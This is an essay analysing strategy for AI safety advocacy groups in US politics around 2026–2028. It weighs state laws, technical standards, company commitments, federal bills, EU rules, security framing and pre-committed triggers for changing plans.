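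On the fast view, the best federal work is on policies that Trump and a Democratic Congress might both accept. Democrats will control spending bills, other bills that Congress has to pass, and Senate confirmation of officials, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026). A short provision on AI testing has a better chance inside one of those bills than as a separate bill, because Trump couldn't veto it without vetoing everything else in the bill. Before confirmation votes, senators could also ask Commerce Department nominees how they would run the testing office.

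The 2028 election matters most to someone who expects the crucial years to be 2029 to 2032. If the fastest forecasts are right, the election will come too late. If AGI arrives around 2050, Americans will have held six more presidential elections by then, including the one in 2028, so expertise and rules that both parties accept matter more than who wins that one.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a sensible test for plans. They shouldn't depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and they shouldn't collapse if the crucial events come later. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Few plans pass both halves of his test alone, but a group can pass by running one project that pays off within a year and another that keeps its value for a decade.

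### How the main options fare

A hostile president can damage all the main options, which also have other weaknesses that would remain under a friendly one. The table is a judgement based on events up to December 2026.

| Option | What a hostile president can do | What limits it even under a friendly one |
|---|---|---|
| State law | Sue, withhold grants, press state leaders | Congress may override it |
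| Technical standards | Stop federal agencies from using them | Companies may ignore them |
| Company commitments | Punish or pressure the company | The company can rewrite them |
| Draft federal bills | Veto them | Most need 60 Senate votes |
| Allies in both parties | Turn party leaders and voters against them | They may want different remedies |
| Rules in other countries | Threaten tariffs | They apply mainly to products sold there |

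**State law** is the most tested of these options. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a tech industry group's count cited by Broadband Breakfast. In 2026, the same group asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. State-level work may also get easier for supporters of AI rules. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues.

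The main threat to state law comes from Congress, possibly through a bill that AI safety groups partly like. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing the duties at the core of Doug Fiefia's Utah bill. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze in an earlier House draft, warning that companies would use it in court against state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel in December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the act would spare state laws that are more protective, but a question raised in Broadband Breakfast is who would decide which laws qualify, which could matter as much as the rule itself.

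States also can't do everything. Keith reports that Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who runs the industry group, complained that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. A state plan is therefore more useful if several states copy the same wording, which would also give Congress something to build on.

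**Technical standards** depend even less on elections. Engineers can agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities whoever is president, and companies can start using the test at once. Without a law, a standard can't force anyone to act on a bad result, but a state, an insurer or a later president can refer to it. Advocates then wouldn't have to write the technical details during a crisis.

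**Company commitments** can begin immediately, which makes them attractive on the fast view. Anthropic let METR examine it and has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones, but such access remains at the company's discretion. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, according to thezvi. A commitment is much stronger if someone outside the company decides when it applies.

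### Is it better to wait for a stronger federal law?

Keeping a draft bill ready takes few resources, and the chance to use it can be brief. After a major accident, legislators may want a text within days. A group can prepare a full bill for use under a sympathetic president, a short amendment to a spending bill and a version for state legislatures, then update them as the technology changes. It should also find sponsors in both parties in advance.

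The choice is harder when a weaker deal is already available, as it was with the June 2026 House draft that included the three-year freeze. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the draft as a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with more support for the government's testing office, in exchange for preemption. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads attacking Trahan. According to Roll Call, one safety group also objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

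Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups expected delay to help them. They have been right about the content so far, since Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure for AI that helps build its successors, but no version has passed.

The fast forecasts make waiting more expensive. Suppose a group could get a law worth 6 units today, or wait a year for a 70 per cent chance of a law worth 10. Waiting is worth 7, so it looks better. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that highly capable AI arrives in the meantime and the later law comes too late, waiting is worth:

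0.7 × 10 × 0.8 = 5.6

The group should then accept the weaker law. With these invented numbers, waiting is the worse choice once the chance of being too late exceeds about 14 per cent. In the real case, Leicht thinks the June draft would probably have failed anyway, so the main harm from the attack may be that other politicians hesitate to offer compromises.

He recommends that donors fund several organisations with different politics and strategies, so that one mistake doesn't make them all fail. If three projects each have a 50 per cent chance of success and would all fail for the same reason, the chance that none succeeds is 50 per cent. If their chances are independent, it falls to 12.5 per cent. The average number of successes stays the same, so spreading money helps most when one success is enough, for example when the goal is to have one trusted adviser to whichever candidate wins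 in 2028.

Leicht takes the case against this seriously. Democrats will probably lead on technology rules and can't easily defy labour unions, child safety groups and public opinion, so safety groups might achieve more by joining that coalition. That strategy fits the new Congress, but it leaves the field badly placed if a Republican wins the presidency in 2028. Even before then, a bill needs Republican votes in the Senate.

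### What can other countries require of US developers?

Foreign governments can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

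These rules can help Americans too. Once a company has tested a model for Europe, it can use the results elsewhere at very little cost, and a US senator can ask why American customers should get less protection. The effect doesn't depend on who wins in 2028, though a president can threaten tariffs, as Trump did in 2025 against countries with digital rules he disliked.

But a company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. The EU also can't order a US developer to release a model, and it can't stop the Pentagon from using one, because the Act excludes military uses. On the fast view, the Act's biggest gap is AI that companies use only internally. Some duties begin before release if a developer plans to sell the model in Europe, but the Act largely doesn't cover a model kept for the developer's own research in California. The acceleration METR described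 involved unreleased models of this kind.

The United Kingdom offers expertise more than legal power. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with developers' agreement, and its methods and trained staff would remain whoever wins an American election. The Netherlands, Taiwan and a few other places have stronger leverage because they supply chips or the machines to make them. They could in theory refuse to sell to a dangerous AI project, but they rely on the United States for trade and security, so they would find it hard to refuse the US government.

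Work abroad is therefore a good choice for someone who already has the citizenship, language or contacts. An experienced Washington lobbyist would give up a great deal by switching.

### When does a change of argument become a change of goal?

The November 2024 advice was for AI safety groups to emphasise national security and economic strength under Trump. The general idea was reasonable, but the advice included several wrong guesses about the new administration.

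| What the advice expected | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump would keep tightening chip controls on China | His administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips |
| The Defense Department might become a key ally of AI safety | The department tried to cut off Anthropic over two safety limits |
| Limits on who could use powerful models might take more than four years | Export controls closed some Anthropic models to the public in June 2026 |

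The advice was also right that the presidency would have unusually large swings. In November 2026, amid the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to Lau and colleagues. Groups that had kept making the security case to Republicans in Congress were then well placed to help with the chip bills.

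Changing the argument is honest if the group believes the new reason and wants the same rule as before. The danger is that an argument can justify more than the group intended:

| Measure | Security argument for it | What the same argument might also support |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | It keeps them from China | Excluding outside safety testers |
| Limiting chip exports | It preserves an American lead | Removing limits on US developers |
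| Government testing for cyber abilities | It reveals new weapons | Unrestricted military use of the models |

A group can guard against this by writing down what a policy must contain before deciding how to present it. If the final bill protects models from theft but bars independent testers, the group can see that it has given up part of its goal. The group should also be willing to let a Democratic senator read the memo it wrote for a Republican. If that would be embarrassing, it has probably promised them different things.

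Security arguments can also favour slowing down. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model. Someone who mainly fears China could accept that as a reason to slow down until security improves. But a group that wants a pause has changed its goal if it tells officials only that America must move faster, even if officials prefer that message.

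Groups can often avoid the problem by finding advocates who already believe the argument. Leicht mentions Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic, as someone who is hawkish on AI security and clearly not an effective altruist. A former general can make the case for securing AI models more convincingly than a safety researcher who has only recently started talking about China.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

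People who have spent years on a plan can usually find a reason to continue it. A group can resist this by naming, in advance, the events that would make it change course. A good trigger is something outsiders can observe, and it comes with a particular response. Here are three examples for a group that works mainly on federal policy:

| Event | Who judges | Response |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 September 2027, no Senate bill on AI safety has four Republican co-sponsors | Anyone, from congressional records | Move half the lobbying staff to state bills and standards |
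| The president openly refuses to obey a Supreme Court ruling | Two constitutional lawyers, one from each party, whom the group names beforehand | Oppose any plan that gives the executive branch sole control of the strongest models |
| Two outside evaluators find AI progress at a leading developer running above three times its historical rate | The evaluators' published reports | Suspend projects that can't pay off before January 2029 |

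The first number comes from the four Republican votes that Democrats need to end a filibuster. Missing the deadline wouldn't prove that a law was impossible, since senators sometimes vote for bills they didn't sponsor. The group should move only if it thinks that missing the deadline lowers the chance of federal success below the point where moving is worthwhile, which was 25 per cent in the earlier example.

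The second trigger responds to democratic erosion by changing the group's AI policy, and leaves election work to others.

The third goes just beyond METR's current range. Requiring two evaluators guards against a mistake by either, although both could depend on data the developer chose to show them. The group should also decide when to reverse the response, for example if estimates are below 1.3 times the historical rate a year later.

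A trigger for changing plans needs precise wording, such as a number of co-sponsors on a bill, because companies and critics can argue for months about whether progress counts as "dramatic". But if a group publishes every trigger, a senator who opposes AI rules could discourage colleagues from signing on until the deadline passes and the lobbyists leave. The group can avoid this by giving its triggers to its board and main funders instead, who can then ask why it hasn't acted on them.
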